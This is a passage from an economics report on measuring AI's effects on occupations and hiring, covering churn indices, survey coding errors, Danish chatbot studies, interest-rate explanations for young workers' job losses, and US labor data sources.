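Each of these percentages equals the sum of the absolute changes in occupations' shares of employment, multiplied by one plus the growth rate of employment. The dissimilarity index is half that sum, without the adjustment for growth. The American workforce grew by at least 40 percent in each decade of the nineteenth century, so the 60 percent for the 1850s corresponds to a dissimilarity index of about 21 percent. The 14 percent for the 2000s, when employment grew slowly, corresponds to about 7 percent.

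Atkinson and Wu conclude that occupational churn is at a historic low. The contrast with the nineteenth century and the 1960s is too large for most objections to overturn, but the last row covers only five years. At the same pace, churn over a full decade would be about 12 percent with the older categories and 20 percent with the newer ones, so the early 2010s did not clearly have less churn than the 2000s. Measured churn in the 2000s is also about a fifth lower with the 1950 categories, which lack many later kinds of work, than with the newer ones.

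These histories suggest what a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution would look like. More than 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1880, and about 3 percent were in 1970. The share fell by about 4 points a decade, and between 1940 and 1970 farming alone added about 0.4 points a year to the dissimilarity index. A shift of 0.4 percent of today's employment each year would be about 700,000 jobs, or a little under 60,000 a month. Employers make more than 5 million hires a month, so a change as large as the disappearance of American farm work could amount to about 1 percent of monthly hiring.

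AI might not raise the rate at which workers switch occupations by much. Between 1880 and 1970, farming lost on average about a quarter of its employment share each decade, about as much as retirement alone could have removed. After 1940 its share fell by more than 40 percent a decade, too fast for retirement to account for all of the decline. If AI shrank an occupation at farming's average pace from 1880 to 1970, the first sign would be fewer young people entering it.

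An occupation can also persist long after the invention of the technology that replaces it. Atkinson and Wu note that engineers developed self-service elevators in the 1920s, but the number of elevator operators in the United States kept rising, to about 114,000 in 1950, and did not approach zero until 1990.

AI might affect jobs faster than technologies that needed new physical structures, such as elevator shafts. Deming and colleagues still expect its effects to take decades. They suggest looking for large, steady falls in the employment share of exposed jobs, especially where demand for a product grows little as people become richer. Food is the classic example, and they consider education and health care unlikely ones.

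Retail sales workers' share of employment fell from 7.5 percent in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023, a loss of about a quarter. That is close to farming's average rate of decline, though retail sales started from a much smaller share. Deming and colleagues suspect that online retailers' use of AI to predict demand and recommend products contributed. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers grew by almost 60 percent. These figures don't show whether any former shop assistants now work in warehouses.

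### The mix since ChatGPT

When Deming and colleagues extended the 2010s to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the jump arose because employment shares had twelve years to change instead of ten. But most of it must have come after 2019, because churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any earlier decade. The pandemic began in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so language models cannot have caused most of this acceleration.

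The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the occupational mix from November 2022 onward. Its first analysis, in October 2025, used a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the introduction of computers and of the internet. The mix had changed only marginally faster than in the earlier periods, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

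The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had also stayed steady, and unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. Ahn and Carollo, who used data through May 2026 and also accounted for AI adoption, found that people who had permanently lost a job did increasingly come from exposed jobs. The Budget Lab's updated analysis of October 14, 2026 found no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

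This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval but much weaker evidence against a gradual one, for the reasons the history of farming suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that their method could miss effects on particular occupations or groups of workers.

Small differences in the index between periods are also hard to interpret, for two reasons. The index ignores direction, so waiters returning to restaurants after the pandemic raise it just as much as clerks losing their jobs to software. And because it adds up absolute values, sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling. If two random samples of 60,000 workers were drawn from a single workforce that was divided equally among 20 occupations, the index between them would average about 1 percent, more than two years' worth of the decline of farming. With 400 occupations it would average about 4.6 percent. Pooling twelve months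 of interviews reduces this error but does not remove it. Comparisons between eras are therefore fair only if the surveys had similar sample sizes and equally detailed categories.

### Why switching is hard to measure

A measure of individual switching would capture the offsetting moves that the index misses, but it is far more prone to error. In a typical survey, people describe their work in a few words, and a coder assigns the description to one of several hundred occupations. A coder could reasonably classify somebody who "does the accounts and runs the office" as a bookkeeper one month and an office manager the next.

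Suppose that coders make independent errors on 5 percent of records each month. A worker who has not changed occupation appears unchanged only if the coder is right both times, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of cases. If errors never happen to match or cancel, the measured switching rate is:

measured rate = 1 − (1 − e)² × (1 − true rate)

where e is the share of records coded wrongly.

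| True monthly switching rate | Measured rate with 5% errors | Measured rate with 4% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| 4% | 13.4% | 11.5% |

When 5 percent of occupation codes are wrong, most measured switching is false, and a doubling of the true rate from 2 to 4 percent raises the measured rate by about a sixth. Even that rise is visible only if the error rate stays constant. If true switching doubled while better training or software cut coding errors from 5 to 4 percent, the measured rate would fall slightly, from 11.6 to 11.5 percent.

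The same errors distort the occupational mix much less. Some bookkeepers are miscoded as office managers and some office managers as bookkeepers, so the errors partly cancel in the totals. The remaining bias is similar at both dates if coding practice does not change. This is one reason the net measure is easier to publish and compare, even though the gross measure would be more informative.

Survey designers reduce the noise by asking directly about change, a method called dependent interviewing. Since 1994, the Current Population Survey has asked people who stayed with the same employer whether their work activities changed. If they report no change, the survey keeps the previous month's occupation, and no coder has to classify the job again. This removes most false switches, but it can miss real ones when a respondent says "no change" to get through the interview. The survey also interviews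 each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for another four. People describe their jobs afresh after the break, so comparisons a year apart still contain much of the error.

Researchers can clean the data afterwards by discarding changes that reverse. If a person's code goes from clerk to bookkeeper and back to clerk in three months, the bookkeeper code is probably a mistake. This method delays early warning because it requires later interviews, and it also deletes real moves that did not last.

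Résumé data are another way to avoid relying on occupation coders. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses LinkedIn profiles to follow young workers and finds that they move quickly to better-paid and less routine occupations in their first decade of work. Measures of switching must therefore adjust for age, because a workforce with fewer young people would switch less for reasons unrelated to AI. Gaur also notes that a person's current exposure is a poor predictor of their future exposure, since a programmer may be on the way to becoming a software manager. If AI removes programming jobs, it may change who can become a manager ten years later, an effect that current switching rates cannot measure.

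Revisions to the official list of occupations cause a different problem, because people can change code without changing work. ITIF gives the example of decorators and window dressers, whose numbers in the harmonized census data grew for at least seventy years up to 1960 and were zero in 1970. The same data contain 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. Atkinson and Wu replaced the 1940 zero with the midpoint of the 1930 and 1950 figures. Where an occupation seemed to have disappeared because of recoding, they also set its earlier number to zero.

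When the list of occupations is revised, statisticians can usually still track the occupational mix by converting old categories into new ones. If 60 percent of the people in an old category belong in one new category and 40 percent in another, they divide its employment in those proportions. Deming and colleagues chained three such conversions to cover 1880 to the 2020s, and could do so only for broad groups. The method fails for individuals, because the proportions don't determine which new category a particular person belongs to. A switching rate measured across a revision is therefore close to meaningless. The Current Population Survey adopted its present list in January 2020, just before the pandemic, which makes the years before ChatGPT a particularly awkward baseline.

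A fixed list of occupations also omits new ones until its next revision. In the meantime, coders have to put people who supervise AI systems into an existing category, so a person who has moved into a new kind of work may appear not to have moved. This matters more if, as the earlier evidence on entrepreneurship suggests, much new work begins in new firms.

### Moves between occupations in Denmark

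Danish data avoid much of this noise because employers report each worker's earnings, hours and occupation to the authorities every month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to surveys of people in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, from software developers to teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 completed the survey each time. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, and Danes had taken up AI at rates similar to Americans.

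They then compared people who had used AI chatbots at work with people of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation who had not. Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged the technology and 4 percent more if it did not, but these gaps already existed before November 2022. Over the next two years, neither earnings nor recorded hours changed differently for the two groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

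At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, total hours, job creation and job destruction also changed in line with those at other workplaces. The estimates again rule out an effect on total hours above 2 percent, and an effect on monthly job flow rates above 0.5 percent of employment. The limit on job flows is fairly loose, because 0.5 percent a month adds up to as much as 6 percent over a year.

Denmark, like the United States, has seen fewer young people in several exposed occupations. By Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates, firms that encouraged chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of a decline of about 0.6 points in young workers' share of employment. Comparing these firms with others would miss employers that stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it. They recognize this possibility, which is hard to exclude because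 most of the American evidence points to hiring as the source of the decline.

Hours worked in a person's latest occupation were the one outcome in the official records that changed with chatbot use. Between November 2022 and December 2024, these hours rose among chatbot users relative to non-users by about 4 percent of a full-time job, as if four more users in every hundred had moved into a new occupation. The effect was strongest among IT support staff and, less clearly, office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training.

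A difference of four in a hundred, spread over 25 months, is 0.16 percentage points a month. In a survey with a 5 percent coding error rate, the measured rate would rise by about 0.14 points, from a level of more than 11 percent that is mostly noise. The Danish records can detect a change this small, but an ordinary household survey almost certainly could not.

It is less clear that chatbots caused the moves. Chatbots may give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack, as several experiments suggest, or people who have just started an unfamiliar job may be the most inclined to ask a chatbot for help. Users and non-users changed occupation at similar rates before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely that users were simply more prone to moving. The moves could still have come before the chatbot use, because people who changed occupation in 2023 for unrelated reasons and then started using a chatbot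 would produce the same result.

The same caution applies to pay. The earnings of chatbot users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and about 3 of those points reflect moves into better-paid occupations. But people who change occupation by choice often do so for higher pay, and the comparison group was not limited to non-users who had also switched. The switchers tended to move into occupations even more exposed to AI than the ones they had left, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were driving them out.

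Everyone in the survey held an exposed job in June 2024, so it captures moves into those jobs much better than moves out of them. To check for displacement, Humlum and Vestergaard followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. People whose employers later encouraged chatbot use were no more likely to change occupation than others. This suggests that these employers had not pushed people out of their occupations by the end of 2024, although AI systems have become much more capable since then.

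### When the job title stays the same

Most of the change in the Danish study happened within jobs. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools even where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17 percent where employers did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or compliance with rules, and about a quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Some people who had never used a chatbot also took on new work, including one in ten of the teachers who did not use them, largely because their students did. None of this changes anyone's occupation, so it does not affect the dissimilarity index or the switching rate.

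Job advertisements can show some of these changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to extract three to ten tasks from each of 9.37 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. A second model judged whether generative AI could halve the time each task takes, giving half weight to tasks that would need additional software. This gives each advertisement its own exposure score, whereas exposure is usually scored for a whole occupation.

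Average exposure rose to a peak of 41.5 percent in early 2022, fell to a low of 37.8 percent and then partly recovered. To find out why, Wang and colleagues grouped the advertisements into cells, each containing one occupation, industry and level of seniority, and divided the change since 2021 into three parts:

change = Σ (w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σ w₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

Here w is a cell's share of all advertisements and E is its average exposure, where 0 marks 2021 and 1 marks the later period. The first sum is reallocation, the effect of advertising for different jobs. The second is redesign, the effect of different tasks in the same kind of job. The third is the interaction when both happen at once.

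In an invented example, half of all advertisements are for bookkeepers, with 60 percent exposure, and half are for care workers, with 20 percent. Average exposure is 40 percent. Later, bookkeepers account for only 40 percent of advertisements, and their exposure has dropped to 50 percent because employers no longer mention data entry. Average exposure is now 32 percent. Reallocation explains 4 points of the 8-point fall and redesign explains 5. The interaction offsets 1 point because the redesigned job had also become rarer.

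In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onward, reallocation accounted for 52 percent of the decline, redesign for 39.5 percent and the interaction for 8.5 percent. Advertisements for senior jobs changed earlier and mainly through reallocation, which made up 71 percent of their decline. Advertisements for junior jobs changed through a broader mix of the three. If these estimates are right, a measure that only counts people by occupation would have missed at least 39.5 percent of the change in what employers asked for.

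Wang and colleagues interpret the second part as evidence that firms are redesigning work around AI, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. Average exposure began to fall before ChatGPT's release. The data also cover only advertised jobs, so they contain nothing about the tasks of existing employees, and employers can rewrite an advertisement without changing the job. The mix of employers within a cell can change as well. If large software companies stopped advertising while hospitals' suppliers and local consultancies continued, the average posting for a programmer at the same level and in the same industry would list different tasks, even if no employer had redesigned any jobs.

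The shift is also modest. The fall from peak to trough was less than 4 percentage points, and the 52 and 39.5 percent are shares of an even smaller decline, measured from 2021.

Occupational titles can also change while the work stays the same. American employers had about four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and Deming and colleagues suspect that some of them are supervisors with a new title. Such relabeling raises both the dissimilarity index and the switching rate. It could easily become more common with AI, since employers have reasons to call an analyst an "AI specialist" even if the work hasn't changed.

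Better evidence on tasks would help with both problems, but the standard American source is slow to update. The exposure scores in most studies rely on O*NET, the government's database of what each occupation involves, which updates occupations on a rolling five-year cycle. A researcher in 2026 may be estimating how much of an occupation AI can do from a description written before ChatGPT. The Current Population Survey's monthly question about changed activities is more current, although few people in the most exposed jobs answer yes. Denmark's approach, which links workers' answers about their new tasks to official records, is the most informative available, but its latest answers are from the end of 2024.

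## Separating AI from other causes

Hiring in occupations exposed to AI falls in much the same way whether employers expect AI to do the work, have fewer customers, or can no longer borrow cheaply. Economists debated a similar problem in the 1980s.

### An old dispute about dispersion

In 1982 the economist David Lilien argued that shifts of demand between industries, more than general slumps, caused the ups and downs of American unemployment. His evidence was a measure of how unevenly industries were growing:

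σ = √( Σ wᵢ (gᵢ − g)² )

Here gᵢ is employment growth in industry i over the year, wᵢ is that industry's share of all workers and g is total employment growth. If every industry grows at the same pace, σ is zero. It rises when some industries expand while others shrink. Unemployment tended to be high when σ was high, and Lilien inferred that people were losing jobs in shrinking industries faster than they could move to growing ones.

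Abraham and Katz (1986) showed in *Cyclical Unemployment* that an ordinary recession can produce the same correlation. Suppose services and manufacturing each employ half the workforce. In a normal year, service employment grows by 3 percent and manufacturing employment by 1 percent. For each percentage point that GDP growth falls below trend, employment growth drops by half a point in services and by one and a half points in manufacturing.

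| GDP growth | Services | Manufacturing | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point above trend | +3.5% | +2.5% | 0.5 points |
| On trend | +3.0% | +1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 3 points below trend | +1.5% | −3.5% | 2.5 points |

In the bottom row, demand has weakened everywhere, but nobody has switched from buying factory goods to buying services. σ is still two and a half times its normal value because manufacturing is more sensitive to weak demand. Unemployment rises in the same year.

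The example works because the slow-growing industry is also the more cyclical one. Abraham and Katz found the same pattern in the real economy. Across 11 sectors between 1949 and 1980, the correlation between trend growth and sensitivity to the cycle was −0.52. They add that σ can also rise in downturns if industries differ in sensitivity to the cycle and firms find it cheaper to cut workers than to hire them.

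Abraham and Katz proposed using vacancies to tell whether unemployment rose because demand had shifted between industries or because demand was weak overall. If demand has shifted, the growing industries have posts they cannot fill, so vacancies and unemployment rise together. If demand is weak overall, vacancies fall as unemployment rises. The United States had no national count of vacancies at the time, so Abraham and Katz used help-wanted advertisements in newspapers in 51 cities, divided by payroll employment, and reran Lilien's regression with this as the outcome. By their estimates, a typical year-to-year rise in σ (one standard deviation) went with about 0.7 points more unemployment and about 9 percent fewer advertisements, whereas Lilien's explanation required vacancies to rise. British data, which included actual vacancies, gave a similar result.

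Later work attributed some unemployment to reallocation. Brainard and Cutler (1990), in *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, measured reallocation from the spread of stock returns and attributed about 40 percent of the average level of unemployment to it, but much less of the variation over time. Palley (1992), in *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment*, also found that economy-wide shocks were the main cause of fluctuations in unemployment.

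The vacancy test would detect AI moving work from clerks to technicians, because unfilled technician posts would pile up while clerks searched. But it could not distinguish a hiring freeze caused by AI from a slump, because vacancies for clerks would fall in both cases. Ahn and Carollo found that vacancies per job seeker have stayed below their pre-pandemic level only for highly exposed workers, which counts against a general shortage of demand but not against a slump confined to office work. They also found a widening spread in job seekers' chances of being hired, but, as with σ, a slump that hits some occupations harder would widen it too.

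### What changed in early 2022

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Around the same time, technology companies started reversing their rapid pandemic hiring.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that these events explain most of what others attribute to AI. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer. They analyzed 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The decline began months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and companies are unlikely to have replaced staff with it within months of its release. OpenAI did not let other companies build ChatGPT's underlying models into their software until March 2023, and it released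 a business version that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

Exposed occupations are also concentrated in particular industries. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional and technical services, against less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Postings for exposed occupations also fell further than those for other occupations in early 2020, when AI could not have been the reason.

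A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike can look as if it targets young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. Older groups would stay the same size, because as many people would age into them as out of them. Postings for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI did in fact fall roughly in parallel.

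*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also finds little sign in job postings of a distinct fall in labor demand caused by AI.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims, grouped by the claimant's last occupation. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In a regression that left out interest rates, Frank and colleagues found a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. The effect became insignificant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

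This regression has trouble separating the effect of AI from that of interest rates, which were high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release. An AI effect that began in 2023 and persisted would look much like an effect of high rates. Unemployment claims also leave out new graduates, who have usually not worked long enough to qualify, and people whose search outlasts their benefits. Slow hiring would affect these groups most. Frank and colleagues use LinkedIn profiles to track graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader tightening of the job market.

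Other explanations fit the same dates. From 2022, American tax law required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers previously had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it had at least $800,000 of taxable profit in the first year. A Brookings review of the research adds that occupations also differ in remote work, exposure to tariffs and dependence on immigrant workers. It cautions against relying on companies' explanations for their own job cuts, since a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to overhiring.

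### The replies

The main target of these criticisms is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen well behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, and it tested several of the rival explanations.

To account for interest rates, they used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in monetary policy. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is highly sensitive and barely exposed. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

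The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is poor for this purpose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the rate increases of 2022 affected office work. It also does not distinguish young workers from others. Meng and Chen ran a similar check with a different measure, but it failed a preliminary test. The industries ranked as most sensitive should have lost clearly more employment than others after rates rose, but the difference was small and uncertain. They conclude that they cannot rule out interest rates as a cause.

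The timing since 2022 is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by late 2022. If the decline had only been a reversal, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

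Excluding technology companies or computer occupations barely changes the result, which also counts against the tax change as a full explanation. Workers aging out of the youngest group may not fully explain the divergence either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar one in occupations that do not require a degree, where people start work earlier and the youngest group depends less on a yearly intake of graduates.

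The most important control is education. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the gap from 18 points to 9, with a standard error of about 5. The smaller figure is more accurate if graduates are struggling for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data don't establish which explanation is right.

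The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 when they control for shocks to each firm. They concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Hardly anyone now argues that AI caused the drop in 2022 and early 2023, and the remaining dispute is about what came later.

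### Young workers after three shocks

Meng and Chen compared the recent decline with what happened to young workers after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They used government payroll records for 21 states and compared people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44, in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and in all others. The triple difference combines four changes in employment:

T = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

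Subtracting the change for young workers in other industries removes the effects of anything that hurt all young people, and subtracting the older workers' gap removes the effects of anything that hurt all workers in exposed industries equally. The table gives changes in log employment, which are close to percentage changes when small.

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
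|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |
| Standard error | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

For the recent period, the calculation is (−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069), which is about −0.18. Relative to employment in other industries, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent more than older people's. The same calculation gives almost the same number for the two recessions.

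Meng and Chen sorted industries by exposure to today's language models in all three periods, although no such models existed in 2001 or 2008. Young people evidently lose ground in the high-exposure industries whenever hiring stops. Abraham and Katz's objection therefore applies here too, because a difference in how sensitive industries are to downturns can be mistaken for a shift in demand.

After the earlier recessions, though, exposed industries lost both younger and older workers, whereas their employment of older workers has recently risen slightly, by an amount within the margin of error. There was also no recession between 2022 and 2025, so a decline as large as a recession's still needs an explanation. The triple difference almost always lay between −0.084 and +0.083 across 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, outside the 2008–09 recession.

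As a further check, Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries. Only about 0.2 percent of shuffles gave a result as extreme as the real one. When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, so that a software publisher could swap with a broadcaster but not with a restaurant, the figure was 12 percent. The pattern within sectors could therefore be due to chance, and something affecting whole sectors may have produced much of the overall pattern.

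The monthly household survey supports the result only weakly. Its triple difference for July 2025 to September 2026 is −0.127, but this shrinks to −0.020, with a standard error of the same size, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had barely changed in absolute terms, but it fell behind because their employment in other occupations grew.

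These results differ greatly between the broad and narrow definitions of a hire. The figures below are contributions to the recent triple difference, so a negative number for separations means that separations reduced young people's relative employment.

| Definition | Hires | Separations | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started or left during the quarter | −0.046 | −0.191 | −0.237 |
| Hires still employed at its end, and exits from jobs that existed at its start | −0.148 | −0.089 | −0.237 |

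Both rows come to −0.178 after adding a remainder of +0.059, which includes people aging into and out of the groups. Separations account for 81 percent of the net loss in the top row, while hires account for 62 percent in the bottom row. The entire 0.102 difference between the rows comes from people who started and left within one quarter. The same difference appeared in both earlier recessions and was somewhat larger, at an estimated 0.171 and 0.149.

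Meng and Chen acknowledge that their data cannot show whether young people were kept out of exposed jobs or lost them, whether jobs have become shorter, or whether generative AI caused the decline. The records contain no information on which workplaces adopted AI, why people left, or whether the employer tried to replace them. Meng and Chen also chose many of the comparisons, including the random shuffles, after seeing their main results, and they label these exploratory. The paper is most useful as a warning that the pattern many people take as distinctive of AI has appeared twice before.

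### A baseline that was already moving

Comparing the present with the past to find AI's effect requires knowing what would have happened without AI. This is unusually hard for gross flows because American job reallocation had been falling for decades. According to the Census Bureau's annual counts, the jobs employers created and destroyed each year added up to about a third of employment in the early 1980s and about a quarter by the late 2010s.

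Economists disagree about why job flows declined. New firms became scarcer, perhaps because the labor force was growing more slowly, and young firms expand and fail fastest. Work by John Haltiwanger and co-authors suggests that established firms also became less responsive to changes in their own productivity, so a business that became more efficient than its rivals added fewer workers than it once would have.

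Suppose that the annual reallocation rate is 24 percent in 2026. These invented but realistic baselines give three different readings of that one figure.

| Baseline | Expected rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–19 | 24% | None |
| The pre-pandemic decline, continued to 2026 | 22% | A surge of 2 points |
| Average of the reopening years, 2021–22 | 26% | A freeze of 2 points |

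Two percentage points of private employment is more than 2.5 million jobs created or destroyed in a year, so the choice of baseline could hide a large effect or produce a false one. Most studies date the start of AI's effects to ChatGPT's release, which puts the post-pandemic reopening boom in the baseline and makes later job and worker flows look more frozen.

Comparing industries exposed to AI with others separates AI's effect from other causes only if reallocation had been following the same trend in both groups, and it had not. In retailing, reallocation fell through the 1980s and 1990s as chains displaced small shops, while in high technology it rose until about 2000 and then fell.

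### Designs that could isolate AI

Frank and colleagues object to treating ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, because language models improved steadily before and after it, and employers may act on what they expect AI to do. They cite a randomized experiment on such expectations, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities judged more office work automatable but did not change their hiring plans.

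A better starting point is the date each firm adopted AI, provided that it comes before the change in employment. Even this does not show that adoption was the cause, since a company that already plans to cut staff may buy AI to help it cope. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring each firm's exposure from data that predate the AI tools. The Dallas Fed followed a constant set of Texas firms and measured their exposure from the occupations they had advertised for before ChatGPT, which they could not have chosen in response to it. The more exposed firms had cut postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. But firms that advertised for many office workers in 2021 may also have over-hired, which could explain some of the cuts.

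Comparing workers within one firm removes some of the effects of other causes. Suppose an insurer normally hires 40 junior claims clerks and 40 junior maintenance workers a year. High interest rates lead it to cut both to 30, and AI then reduces clerk hiring to 24. Comparing the insurer's clerk hiring with that of a hospital where nothing changed shows a shortfall of 16, while comparing it with the insurer's own maintenance hiring shows a shortfall of six, which is AI's share. The method fails if high rates reduce the insurer's clerk hiring more than its maintenance hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that controls for firm-wide shocks cannot remove such differences between occupations. It also misses jobs lost at competitors.

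Placebo tests apply the same method where AI cannot have had an effect. If the method still finds an effect, something else is responsible. Some placebos are weaker than they appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers as a comparison group because AI should threaten them less, but a hiring freeze for any reason would also spare them, since employees keep aging into the older groups while no new hires refill the youngest.

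A harder test is whether a pattern attributed to AI also appeared before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude rather than use it as an aid. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Meng and Chen looked for it in the household survey, measuring the difference between the two kinds of occupation relative to 2022. The difference was −0.045 in 2025–26, with a standard error of 0.077. The average for 2018 to 2021 was larger in magnitude, at −0.071.

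## The data that exist and when they arrive

To compare staffing in each occupation before and after employers adopt AI, researchers need to know which establishments changed their staff, which occupations the affected workers held, and whether the employer used AI. American statistical agencies collect all of this, but in separate surveys and records. They publish some within days and some only after years. The publication lag in the table is the time from the end of the period measured to the release of the figure.

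| Source | What it counts | Frequency | Publication lag | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | People who file for benefits | Weekly | Five days | The next week |
| Business Formation Statistics | Applications for a business tax number | Monthly | Under two weeks | With later releases |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Business conditions and AI use | Every two weeks | A few weeks at most | Rarely |
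| Current Population Survey (the household survey) | People in and out of work, and moves between the two | Monthly | About three weeks after the survey week | Seasonal adjustment, once a year |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | Monthly | One month | The next month, and once a year |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators and Job-to-Job Flows | Hires, separations and moves between employers | Quarterly | Four to nine months | With each release |
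| Business Employment Dynamics | Job creation and job destruction | Quarterly | Almost seven months | Once a year |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay in each occupation | Yearly | Six to eleven months | Rarely |
| Business Dynamics Statistics | Job creation and job destruction by age of firm | Yearly | Well over two years | With each edition |

### Fast surveys with little detail

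The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey is the quickest official count of hires and separations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published October's figures on December 1, from a sample of roughly 16,000 establishments (Beech, 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth). Hires fell by 104,000 in October to 5.365 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting*). The Bureau had just revised its September estimate up by 67,000, which is more than half the size of October's fall.

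The survey records an employer's industry but not the occupations of the people it hires or loses, so October's rise in openings in finance and professional services is hard to interpret. An opening at an insurer could be for a claims clerk or for an engineer building software to replace claims clerks. Across all industries, the share of jobs that were open had risen to 4.6 percent from a low of 4.0 percent in December 2025, according to Irwin.

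The household survey records occupations, but its interviewers return to the same addresses instead of following people who move. Someone who moves to another city for a new job drops out of the sample, so the survey misses some of the job changes that a large reorganization of work would cause.

Nobody collected the household survey for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down. Flows compare the same people in consecutive months, so the missing survey removed the flows from September to October and from October to November. It also prevented comparisons of October 2025 with October 2024 or October 2026.

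Data on unemployment insurance claims come out on the Thursday after each week ends. In some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits, according to a Bureau estimate that Beech cites. Some did not know they qualified, and some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down. Independent contractors usually cannot claim.

The Census Bureau publishes its count of business applications nearly as quickly, with the November 2026 figures due on December 11. Applicants filed 3.23 million in the first half of 2026, 12.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

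### Detailed records that arrive late

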